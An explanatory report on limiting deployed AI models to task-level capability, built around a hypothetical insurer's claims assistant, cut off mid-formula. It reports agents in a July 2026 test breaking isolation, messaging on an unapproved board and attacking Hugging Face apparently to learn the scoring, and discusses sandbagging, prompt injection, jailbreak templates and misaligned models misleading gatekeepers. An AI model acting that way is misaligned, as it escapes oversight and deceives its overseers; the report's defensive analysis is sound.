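# Limiting deployed AI models to the capability a task needs, and verifying the limit

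## What capability throttling is

Capability throttling means deliberately running an AI model below its full ability, at a level that suits its task. Most organisations that use AI use general models, so a firm that wants help with invoices gets a model that can also write software, explain chemistry and complete projects that take several days. Throttling is meant to keep the help with invoices and remove as many of the other abilities as the task allows, so that an attacker, a careless employee or a misbehaving model can do less harm.

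Capability, in this sense, is what a system can do when someone competently tries to get it to do it. The system's usual behavior is a poor guide to its capability, since a model may go a year without writing malicious code because nobody has asked for any. Elicitation is testers' term for trying to bring out the most a system can do. A claim that a system "cannot" do something is about as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

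A hypothetical insurer receives 500 claims a day. Its AI assistant reads each claim, extracts the facts (dates, policy number, damage, sums) and drafts a decision, which a human claims handler signs or corrects. The assistant runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, which the insurer rents from a provider. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and would make any claim that it is limited. The same model can also plan and carry out long projects, and it can write exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break in. The ability to write exploits exists outside this example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the report of the same name, which over 30 countries back, lists AI agents that had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions.

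Suppose the insurer decides that 95 of every 100 drafts must need no correction. That figure is its performance target, the success rate the task requires, and the insurer fixes it before anyone sets a limit. Excess capability is whatever the deployed system can do beyond that target. If the full model gets 98 drafts in 100 right, the three extra drafts are excess, and so is the exploit writing, but people object only to the exploit writing.

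### What there is to limit

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that are set during training and used to turn an input into an output. Inference means running the model on input text. The model uses its weights to produce output text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much.

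Users almost never reach a base model directly, as Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less*. They call the prompts, filters and tool rules around the weights the "deployment stack". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), weights certainly belong to the model, but activations, the intermediate numbers of a single computation, do not count as a component because they vanish when the computation ends. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can be an important component of the system because it greatly influences the output.

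Capability throttling limits the deployed system, which consists of the model's weights, inference settings, tools, filters and routing. A limit can be built into any of these parts.

| Part | What it does | A limit for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn input into output | Serve a smaller model, or weights that no longer contain exploit writing |
| Inference settings | Govern how much the model reasons and writes, and under what standing instructions | Low reasoning effort; a cap on output tokens |
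| Tools | Let the model search, open files or run programs | Read access to the current claim file only |
| Filters | Screen what goes in and what comes out | Block answers that contain exploit code |
| Routing | Picks the model that answers a request | Answer flagged requests with a less capable model, a fallback |

These limits vary in how firmly they hold, as reasoning effort shows. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation page for this setting on Claude models, lists five levels from low to max and describes the lowest as giving significant token savings "with some capability reduction". Anthropic also warns that effort is a behavioural signal rather than a strict budget, so at a low level the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one. On Claude Fable 5, the lower settings often outperform earlier models at their second-highest setting, so a new model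 with its effort turned down may still be more capable than its predecessor near full effort. Effort is also set in each request, so whoever writes the request can raise it unless the provider's software fixes the value. A separate parameter puts a hard ceiling on the total output of one response, but it doesn't stop a user from sending another request.

In this report, a limit therefore means a stated ceiling on capability, together with the traffic and the period it covers. A setting alone is too loose to count as one. The insurer's limit might be that, between January and June, no request from the claims desk reaches a system that can write a working exploit.

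### One request under four limits

Limiting an AI system can mean restricting what it can do, what it may access, what it will say or how fast it runs. Suppose a claims handler tells an AI assistant that a repair invoice looks altered and instructs it to break into the garage's billing server and fetch the original.

An assistant with limited capability attempts a task beyond its limit and fails. If asked for an exploit, for example, it writes something that looks like one but does not work, and rewording the request does not help.

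A limit on permissions restricts what a model can reach without reducing its capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term sandboxing for such restrictions on a system's ability to affect the outside world directly. For example, an assistant with no internet connection and no tool for running programs cannot break into a computer itself, but its user may still get a working exploit as text and copy it to another machine.

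Developers limit a model's willingness by training it to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has the skill to fulfill them. If a user who was refused asks again, claiming to teach a security course and need a demonstration, the model may comply. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper that argues for hard limits on what AI systems can do, that attackers have widely exploited this trick of presenting harmful requests as educational.

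Limiting a model's speed only delays its results. Suppose the break-in takes 720,000 tokens of reasoning and attempts. At 100 tokens a second, that takes two hours. At 10 tokens a second, it takes twenty, which gives somebody a chance to notice. The same limit increases the time for a 1,000-token claim draft from 10 seconds to 100, a delay the handler can tolerate.

The four partly overlap. Removing the tool for running programs leaves the model's capability unchanged but reduces what the whole system can do. A slow system is less capable for anyone with a deadline, which is why some proposals would slow the hardware itself. To distinguish a capability limit from the others, a tester gives a competent person every chance to get the unwanted result out of the deployed system and checks whether they succeed. A refusal fails this test if the person can get around it with a cover story.

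### Suppression and removal

A capability can be suppressed or removed. Suppression makes it unavailable in use but leaves it in the weights, while removal produces weights that do not contain it. When a model fails to produce an exploit, either may be the reason.

Siddiqui and colleagues classify most existing methods as suppressing a capability rather than removing it. Filters and system prompts affect only the traffic that passes through them. Training on examples of refusal, or on human preferences between answers, mostly teaches a model not to use a skill it still has. Two approaches are meant to remove the capability. One keeps the relevant material out of the training data, and the other, unlearning, retrains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. However, Siddiqui and colleagues cite recent evidence that unlearning can leave traces from which the knowledge re-emerges. They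 also list as an open problem how to certify that a capability is absent when testers have seen only that it failed to appear.

Serving the insurer a smaller model falls somewhere in between. The smaller model's weights lack the skill, but the provider still has the large model and could switch the claims desk to it with one routing change.

Suppression has an advantage for task limits because it is reversible. The provider can keep one set of weights, serve the insurer at one level and a security firm at another, and lift the limit if the work changes. But the limit lasts only as long as the controls around the weights stay in place. A single configuration error can restore the full capability, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its filters. Anyone can download a model with open weights and modify or bypass any part of its pipeline, so Siddiqui and colleagues regard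 control of the training data as the most robust defence for such models.

### Least privilege and stunting

The idea of giving a system no more than its job requires is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called it least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights.

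Another principle in the same paper, equally relevant to throttling, is to decide what to permit and deny the rest by default. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone who then complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice. For the claims assistant, this favours starting with the capabilities that claims work needs over starting with the full model and removing dangerous capabilities one at a time.

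However, the idea of privilege does not transfer automatically from files to a model's skills, which are not stored in separate files with lists of authorised users. In 1975, privilege meant access to stored information. Saltzer and Schroeder even defined "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a given object, so the word referred to permission rather than ability. Rauba and colleagues try to adapt the idea to models with "least-privilege language models", where privilege means the internal computation available to a model on a given request.

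The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to a similar idea through concerns about AI far beyond human ability. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates capability control, which the EA Forum's entry describes as restricting what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which tries to shape its goals. Capability control includes boxing (cutting the AI off from the world), incentives, tripwires that trigger a shutdown, and "stunting". A summary of the relevant chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists slow hardware, less memory and restricted data as ways to stunt an AI.

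Bostrom argued that stunting an AI too much makes it just another piece of dumb software, but stunting it too little may let it overcome its handicaps. Restricting its data has a similar weakness, since an AI allowed to study only peptide chemistry, for example, could work out a great deal that its makers never meant to include. The first problem matters much less to an insurer than to someone who wants a superintelligence's help, because ordinary software that drafts 95 of 100 claims correctly is all the claims desk needs. The second problem remains, so the insurer needs a way to measure how much ability the AI still has.

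*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group note on the same chapter, raises the separate doubt that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only stall the problem, because someone less careful will run an unconstrained AI and overtake the constrained one. It adds that this might be too pessimistic. An insurer's claims assistant is not competing with other AIs in this way, but throttling it achieves less against an attacker who already has an unthrottled model of his own and so gains little from the insurer's.

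### Prohibitions and matters of degree

Siddiqui and colleagues make the fullest recent case for limiting capability. They want developers to treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They argue that alignment depends on context, because an answer that is proper in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and an attacker can supply a false context. Some capabilities should be off limits in every context, such as giving detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. Developers who see control as a by-product of alignment will also tend to try to achieve it only through training. The paper recommends combining controls at three layers (the training data, the learning process, and the deployed system with its filters and tool rules) because each layer fails in a different way.

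One objection is that a fully aligned model would need no such limits, because it would hold back harmful abilities by itself. The paper replies that high-stakes uses need a backstop in case alignment fails. Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove one dangerous skill without harming general reasoning. The paper concedes that perfect removal is hard, but argues that making a skill hard to extract defeats most attackers, who have limited resources, even if it does not defeat the best-equipped ones. That reply seems sound, though it defends something weaker than the absolute prohibition the paper sets out to achieve.

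The paper's case rests on argument and a survey of other people's results. Its most interesting claim is a conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss from alignment training. As support, the paper points out that models sometimes refuse harmless requests, but it acknowledges that current training mixes alignment and capability control so thoroughly that the source of the loss is hard to isolate. If the conjecture is right, it is awkward for throttling, because it would mean that limiting capability is what reduces useful performance.

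Siddiqui and colleagues also mean hard prohibitions, such as "no exploits", whereas throttling to a task is a matter of degree. The assistant needs some long-range planning, for example, because a disputed claim may run to thirty letters and two surveyors' reports, so somebody has to decide how much planning ability is enough. The three layers that Siddiqui and colleagues describe still show where a limit can sit, but its level has to come from the performance target.

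### What the insurer has to settle

The insurer needs to know whether a limit is worthwhile before it throttles the model. A handler already signs every draft, and the provider could withhold internet access. If those measures prevent most of the harm, reducing the model's ability may lead to fewer correct drafts and prevent little further harm.

If a limit looks worthwhile, an instruction in the system prompt, a weaker model or edited weights could enforce it. Each would stop different threats, so the insurer should know whether it is guarding against a curious handler, a forged document with hidden instructions or a thief inside the provider's data centre.

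A regulator or other outside inspector checking a provider's claim may see only the model's answers over the internet. The provider could be serving a different model or configuration from the one it claims, which is called model substitution. The model could also deliberately underperform on the inspector's test, which researchers call sandbagging. Some hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software and weights a machine has loaded. This would help detect substitution on those machines, but it would not show what the weights can do.

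## Deciding whether a limit makes the deployment safer

The case for limiting the claims assistant rests on four premises:

1. The harm a system can do rises with the capability it can exercise.
2. Many tasks need less than a model's full capability.
3. The provider can withhold the excess without missing the performance target.
4. The limit removes more risk than it creates.

All four have to hold for the specific deployment. The last is the hardest to check because it depends partly on what people do when they reach the limit.

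### Whether weaker models are safer

Some kinds of harm require skill. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its own live code. The model could chain several minor flaws together and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit them. An attacker would want the same help, and a model that can't provide it is of little use to him. Rauba and colleagues similarly argue that dangerous biological information was available before language models but took years of training to use, and that a model that explains each step removes much of that barrier.

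However, a weaker model can be more dangerous in other respects. It makes more mistakes, and outsiders may be able to trick it more easily into acting against the people using it. The claims assistant reads letters and invoices from strangers, any of whom could hide an instruction such as "approve this claim in full" in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

The evidence is fairly clear that less capable models make more mistakes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computer tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with and without malicious instructions planted in material the model would read. Without those instructions, GPT-5 completed 92.5% of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5-Nano completed 65%.

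GPT-5, however, was more likely than GPT-5-Nano to follow the planted instructions, acting on them in 26.3% of attacked runs compared with 8.4%. It often mistook a planted instruction for a legitimate part of the job and carried it out along with the rest. GPT-5 still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. In the Llama and Gemma families, though, the larger model resisted better.

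*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models. A successful attack had to make the model do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted better, even though Haiku, the least capable, was the only one of the three that reasoned before answering. Across all 13 models, the link between capability and resistance was weak and could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. *Security Challenges in AI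 Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports little or no consistent link between capability and resistance in an earlier contest.

Harmful requests from the user are a separate problem, and two tests gave conflicting results on how model size affects safety in the Gemma 3 family. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), larger Gemma 3 models gave more unsafe answers, often by adding an ethical disclaimer and then supplying the harmful content in full. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the smallest Gemma 3 model did far worse than the next size up. The choice of prompts alone can probably reverse the order.

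| Test | Less capable model | More capable model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, attacks that worked | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Hidden instructions, runs compromised | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Hidden instructions, runs compromised | Gemma 3 12B: 18.7% | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8% | Nguyen and colleagues |
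| Harmful requests, unsafe answers | Gemma 3 1B: 6.2% | Gemma 3 27B: 14.5% | *SSP-Bench* |
| Harmful requests, jailbreaks that worked | Gemma 3 1B: 63% | Gemma 3 4B: 0% | *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* |

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) likewise finds that vulnerability falls steeply with size in the Llama and Qwen families, but it calls parameter count an unreliable proxy because other models don't follow the pattern. It also finds that wrapping a harmful request in a public jailbreak template raises the log-odds of success by 1.7 to 2.9. A model that complies with 5% of plain requests would then comply with about 22% to 49% of those wrapped in a template.

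Nearly all these comparisons are between separately trained models, whereas throttling changes one model. The closest thing to a before-and-after test compares two variants of Kimi K2, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 30% succeeded against the reasoning variant and 35% against the other. This is a five-point difference in one model, but it is a reason to be wary of low reasoning effort as a safety measure. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a spending cap accidentally throttled Claude Sonnet 4.6 by cutting its runs short. It had the lowest compromise rate of any model, 3.2%, as a result, and they warn against reading this as robustness. The capped model also completed fewer ordinary tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

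A partial reply from the same data is that a weak model that obeys an attacker may still fail at the attacker's task. A judge model found Llama-3.2-3B compromised in 29.9% of runs, but automatic checks for damage, such as a stolen file or an altered password, detected damage in 16.2%. For GPT-5 the two figures were almost equal, at 26.3% and 25.8%. This evidence is only suggestive, because for GPT-5.4 the checks gave a higher figure than the judge did.

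The premise therefore holds for harm that takes skill, but it may not hold for mistakes or hidden instructions, so the insurer would have to test the throttled assistant itself. If the assistant is easier to hijack, better instructions may help. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly told models to ignore planted instructions, which cut the average success rate of a set of especially effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. However, one of the models then completed 16.9 percentage points fewer of its tasks.

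### Rare hard cases

Most claims are routine, and a model far less capable than a frontier model can read a date and a policy number off a form. Rauba and colleagues found some support for this in a small experiment. When they moderately reduced the internal computation available to Pythia-1B, a small open model, it still solved easy bracket-matching problems almost perfectly, but its accuracy on harder ones fell sharply.

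A limited assistant can meet an overall accuracy target and still make many errors on the claims that involve the most money. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 500 daily claims are hard, such as a warehouse fire with three insurers and a disputed cause. The assistant drafts 470 of the 490 routine claims correctly and 6 of the 10 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 95.2%, which meets the 95% target. But if a routine claim averages £2,000 and a hard one £200,000, the hard claims account for two thirds of the money, and the assistant gets four in ten of them wrong.

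The insurer can set a separate target for hard claims, or send them to a person or a stronger model. Rauba and colleagues used Pythia-1B to test an automatic version that starts each request at a low capability setting and raises it when the model's output seems uncertain. This version reached the same accuracy targets with less capability on average, but it had to run some requests several times.

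An attacker can trigger automatic escalation by making a request look hard. The insurer can allow for this by deciding in advance what escalation may unlock. A difficult fire claim may need more reasoning and a longer answer, but it never requires the model to write exploit code.

### Skills that serve good and bad ends

Withholding excess capability is easy only if it separates cleanly from what the task needs. Encouragingly, Rauba and colleagues report that suppressing chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, caused no loss on their other measures. They also warn that clever prompting or further training may recover the suppressed capabilities, and that such controls don't guarantee safety on their own.

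Many useful skills are more closely related to harmful ones than chemistry is to history. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which people need to make vaccines but could also use to make pathogens. At the claims desk, the assistant must know how people forge repair invoices in order to notice a forged one, and a dishonest handler could ask it for that knowledge. Attempts to make models unlearn dangerous material face the same problem.

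A user can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless individually, so that a control that judges each request separately passes all of them. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a model may also combine the harmless facts it retains to rebuild dangerous knowledge that its makers removed. They regard controls around the deployed system as the best defence against this.

These objections matter less when the task requires little of the knowledge that could cause harm. Claims work involves no programming, so the provider can withhold all program code, including pieces that look harmless, and claims handlers will hardly notice. But claims handlers need to know how invoices are forged, so the insurer has to leave that knowledge in place and rely on another safeguard, such as a record of what each handler asks.

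### Bostrom's dilemma

Nick Bostrom worries that stunting an AI too much makes it useless and stunting it too little leaves it dangerous. Let *n* be the capability the task needs and *d* the lowest capability at which the system becomes seriously dangerous. If *n* is below *d*, any limit between them is both useful and safe; otherwise, no such limit exists. When people want a superintelligence to solve problems far beyond their own abilities, *n* may well be above *d*, and even if it isn't, the gap may be too narrow to find.

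This picture treats capability as a single quantity. *Superintelligence 13* raises the question of whether stunting is easier or harder given that an AI will probably have many capabilities, each at its own level. For the insurer, this mostly makes stunting easier, because the assistant can be excellent at reading documents and hopeless at writing exploits. There are then many pairs of *n* and *d*, and in most pairs the two values are far apart.

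The same dilemma applies to general abilities used in all kinds of tasks, such as planning, persistence and keeping track of a long file. An assistant that can follow a disputed claim through thirty letters can probably also sustain a fraud through thirty letters. A limit on planning would either stop it from handling the claim or fail to prevent the fraud. It makes more sense to leave planning unrestricted and withhold something narrower that the harm also requires. For fraud, that might be the power to send letters without a handler's signature.

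### People who go elsewhere

Limiting one model does not remove the capability from other models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag about four months behind the frontier. If that estimate holds for a given skill, withholding the skill from a hosted model delays a determined attacker by about four months. The lag for exploit writing may be longer or shorter.

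A four-month delay has some value if defenders use it to repair their software. A limit also continues to stop people who lack the hardware or patience to run a large model themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues make this argument for imperfect controls in general.

Whether a limit just pushes attackers to another model depends on what they want. An attacker who wants software exploits can get them from any model that writes them, but one who hides an instruction in a claim letter needs the insurer's own assistant, because a downloaded model can't open the insurer's files. Limiting the claims assistant therefore protects more against hidden instructions than against a claims handler who wants help committing crimes.

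Honest users also go elsewhere when a model is restricted. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it presented as capable of advanced cybersecurity work, with safeguards against misuse. Days later the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5, a closely related version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Dozens of security experts and executives then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that these would slow down the people who find and fix flaws before attackers do.

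Stokel-Walker illustrates what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said its team used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one release. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in another release. The better model seems to have helped considerably, though the twelvefold difference may partly reflect how much effort went into each search. Stokel-Walker adds that companies outside the United States might turn to weaker tools, Chinese rivals or workarounds that are harder to monitor.

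The open letter concerned a government order that cut off whole models, which is much blunter than a limit fitted to a task. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports a closer case, in which Fable 5 was criticised for passing cybersecurity questions to less capable models. The article argues, without measuring the effect, that these tools favour defence if as many defenders as possible have them, even if some attackers get them too, and it compares them to open-source software and bug bounties. It also says that Anthropic apologised for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to people it suspected of copying its technology. A silent limit is especially bad for defenders, who may take a weakened model's failure to find a flaw as evidence that the software is sound.

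### Other safeguards

A limit that helps may still be a poor choice if an easier measure would help as much. The main alternatives are restricting the model's tools, monitoring what it does, and alignment training. They differ most in what happens when the model is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend) or the user is malicious.

| Safeguard | If the model is misaligned | If the user is malicious |
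|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Bounds the damage whatever the model's aims, unless it hid some ability during testing | Withholds the skill, but only in this system |
| Tool permissions | Stop the model from acting directly; it can still influence the people who read its output | Protect the systems behind the tools; the user can still carry text away |
| Monitoring | May catch bad behaviour, unless the model conceals it | Can connect requests that look harmless separately; may be too late |
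| Alignment training | Has already failed, at least in part | Stops plain requests; a good cover story may get through |

Tool permissions can make a deployment safer, partly because some of them don't depend on the model's judgement. Siddiqui and colleagues describe information-flow control, which labels text according to how much the operator trusts it. If the insurer labels every claimant's letter as untrusted, any output the letter influenced inherits that label, and the payment system can refuse instructions that carry it. An order to pay hidden in a letter then fails even if the assistant obeys it. However, somebody has to assign the labels correctly, and tracing each document's influence can take more computation than generating the answer.

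Limiting a model's permissions does not stop it from influencing the people who act on its output. Bostrom pointed out that an AI that can communicate only through a narrow channel might still manipulate its human gatekeepers. The claims handler is such a gatekeeper, and a misaligned assistant could mislead the handler with a persuasive but false assessment without using any tools. Monitoring helps, though some monitors depend on reading the model's written reasoning, which Siddiqui and colleagues call fragile.

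Unlike the other safeguards, a capability limit still works when nobody has recognised the model's aims or the user's intentions. Somebody has to think of an action before a rule can forbid it, and a monitor has to recognise the action to catch it. An assistant that can't write exploits can't write unexpected ones either. This is the best argument for adding a limit to the other safeguards, and it is strongest for systems that work for long periods without a person checking each step.

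### The insurer's sums

The order in which the insurer considers its safeguards can change whether a limit looks worthwhile. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year that someone will use an unrestricted assistant to break into its systems, causing a loss of £4 million. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. If throttling the whole model until it just meets the target cut this by three quarters, it would save £15,000 a year. It would also lower the share of correct drafts from 98% to 95%, which means 15 more corrections a day. At five minutes each and £25 an hour, over 250 working days, those corrections would cost about £7,800, so the limit looks worthwhile.

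Suppose the insurer first removes the assistant's internet connection and its tool for running programs, and the expected loss falls to £4,000. The same throttling then saves £3,000 but still costs £7,800. The handlers also have to check 3,750 more faulty drafts a year, and if they overlook one in fifty, 75 more claimants get a wrong decision.

A narrower limit passes easily. If withholding program code leads to one extra correction in every 1,000 drafts, the corrections cost about £260 a year, and the limit may save about as much as the broader one. These figures are invented, and a real insurer could only guess at the chance of a break-in. A limit's costs are easier to estimate than its benefits because the extra corrections happen every day, while a break-in may never occur.

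### A security firm and the Hugging Face incident

A firm that tests its clients' defences needs working exploits. For its analysts, the skill that the insurer wants to withhold is part of the performance target, so there is little excess to remove. Throttling it would cause the problem that defenders complain about. The provider would do better to check who the analysts are, let the model reach only the systems that a client has agreed to have attacked, and keep records. It could still withhold other skills, such as pathogen design, which neither the firm nor the insurer needs.

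The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a harder case. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. It found that about 700 of them joined the attack, and thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

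The incident supports the premise that harm rises with capability, because agents that couldn't hack wouldn't have got in. But capability throttling could hardly have prevented it, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. If OpenAI had throttled that ability, the results would have reflected the throttle instead of what the agents could do. The second premise fails completely in such a test, because the test requires full capability.

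The test's isolation failed. Stronger barriers, or an alarm when agents started writing to one another, would have addressed that directly. OpenAI could also have run fewer agents together or slowed them down. That might have helped, and it wouldn't have spoiled the result if the test didn't need agents to cooperate.

To decide what a limit must withhold, somebody must first find out what the unlimited model can do. For dangerous skills, that means running the model at full strength and trying hard to elicit them. Even a provider that throttles the model for every customer therefore still runs it unthrottled in its own laboratory.

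### When a limit is justified

A limit on a deployed system is justified when the following conditions hold together:

- Someone can name a harm that takes a particular skill, and permissions and monitoring would still leave a substantial risk of it.
- The task meets its target without that skill, on the rare and expensive cases as well as on average.
- Tests of the limited system itself, with hidden instructions and disguised requests, show that it hasn't become easier to hijack, and its extra mistakes cost less than the harm it prevents.
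- The people whom the limit is meant to stop either can't easily get the skill elsewhere or need this particular system because of what it can reach.
- Legitimate users who need the skill know about the limit and have another way to get the work done.

The condition that changes fastest is whether the same capability is available elsewhere. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so a limit whose value depends on keeping a skill scarce needs review several times a year. A limit that protects the insurer's own files from a hijacked assistant needs review less often.

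## Finding the least capability a task needs

To set a limit, the insurer has to find the lowest level of the model that still drafts claims well enough. A level can be any setting the provider offers, such as a smaller model or less reasoning. No formula gives the answer in advance, so the insurer has to experiment:

1. Define a correct draft and estimate what each kind of error costs.
2. Fix the performance target.
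3. Collect test claims that resemble the real work, with extra rare ones.
4. Measure success at every available level.
5. Choose the lowest level that passes.
6. Measure what dangerous ability remains at that level.

The target comes before the measurements because anyone who has seen the results can pick a target that suits the level they already prefer.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use a similar procedure to save money. To cut a model's reasoning short, they test many stopping rules on a sample of the actual workload and deploy the cheapest one that passes. They compared two kinds of rule on 15 combinations of model and task, and in 8 of them, which kind did better depended on the share of errors they allowed. A level that worked for someone else's task is therefore weak evidence about the level needed for claims.

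One of their examples shows why it is hard to predict from a question how much reasoning a model needs. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, a school problem about two people's ages, to which the answer is 109. Stopped after 256 tokens of reasoning, the model answered 112, and after 384 it answered 119. From 512 tokens on it answered 109, although it reasoned for 1,060 tokens when given no limit.

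### What counts as an error

Some errors cost more than others. Correcting a wrong date costs about £2 of a handler's time. An unjustified refusal that the handler overlooks might cost £500 in complaints and compensation. If handlers overlook one error in fifty, each unjustified refusal in a draft costs about £12 on average, six times as much as the wrong date. The insurer might therefore require 95% of all drafts to be correct, but 98% of refusals.

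Dong and colleagues count only the questions that the full model answers correctly and the limited one doesn't. If the full model gets 98% of drafts right and the limit turns at most 3 in every 100 drafts from right to wrong, at least 95% are still right. This measure separates errors the limit causes from errors the full model would have made anyway. It doesn't replace the performance target, because a wrong decision affects a claimant the same way whichever caused it.

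### How many claims to test

An assistant that is right 95% of the time gets *n* claims in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 claims and 4.8% for 59. If the limited assistant drafts 59 test claims without a failure, that supports a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because an assistant below the target would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Quality Digest, a trade publication on quality control, gives the general formula as *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* is the target success rate. At the same confidence, a 98% target for refusals needs 149 flawless drafts, and a 99% target needs 299.

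A test can also allow some errors. If an assistant makes *K* errors on *N* claims, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the standard calculation of the probability that an assistant with error rate *α* would make *K* or fewer. This is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *K*, of C(*N*, *k*) *α*ᵏ(1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* claims out of *N*. The insurer sets *α* to 5%, the highest error rate it accepts, and passes the assistant if the sum is at most 5%. The assistant can then make one error in 93 claims, two in 124, or 38 in 1,000 and still pass.

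Testing only 59 claims takes little work, but it rejects many levels that are good enough. A level that is right 97% of the time passes the 59-claim test only about 17% of the time, compared with about 94% for the 1,000-claim test. After such a failure, the insurer would move up to a level with more capability than the task needs. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) distinguishes targets that look "model-limited", because the observed error rate is too high, from those that look "sample-limited", because the observed rate is low enough but the sample is too small to prove it. In the second case, the insurer should test more claims before it pays for a stronger model.

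*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred cases, because its margin of error shrinks to zero when every answer is right. It would give the same false certainty after 5 correct drafts as after 59. The exact calculation avoids this.

These calculations also assume that the test claims are independent. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set generated from a small stock of seed phrases, where the effective sample size is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of rows. Similarly, the insurer may learn little more from 59 letters about one hailstorm, all written on the same broker's template, than from a handful of them.

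Besides an adequate sample size, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets two conditions for a safety test: the test cases must resemble those met in use, and success must carry over to cases outside the test. The paper is about tests for harmful output, but both conditions apply equally to insurance claims. If 10 in every 500 claims are hard, a random sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none. The insurer should therefore collect hard claims separately and weight them by their actual share of claims when it calculates the overall rate.

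### Choosing among several levels

Testing several levels raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. If three of the insurer's levels fall slightly short and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 15%.

The insurer can avoid this by testing the levels from highest to lowest, stopping at the first failure, and choosing the last level that passed. It would choose an inadequate level only if the first inadequate level it tested passed, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* applies the same method to confidence thresholds, as a special case of a general procedure called Learn-then-Test.

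*Conformal Thinking* (2026) reports 40 repeated trials that show the effect of omitting such a correction. Each trial used a validation set of 50 problems to set a stopping threshold, then measured the error on new problems. Without the correction, the error met the target on average but exceeded it in many individual trials. An insurer sets its level only once, so its error could exceed the target even if the average over repeated trials would not.

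The corrected method also has drawbacks. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses it to decide when a model's quick answers can be trusted, and at strict error targets the method often approves none of them. One threshold it did approve, at a 10% target, had an error rate of 10.5% on new data. The difference is small enough to be chance, though 95% confidence also allows an approved threshold to miss its target occasionally.

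### Giving each request its own level

So far every claim has run at the same level. Rauba and colleagues propose choosing a level for each request so that the average is as low as possible. Written out, their objective is:

minimise E[*g*(*x*)] over *φ*, subject to E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] ≥ *u*₀

- *x* is a request, such as a claim to be drafted, and *s*(*x*) is the information available about it, such as its text or the user's role.
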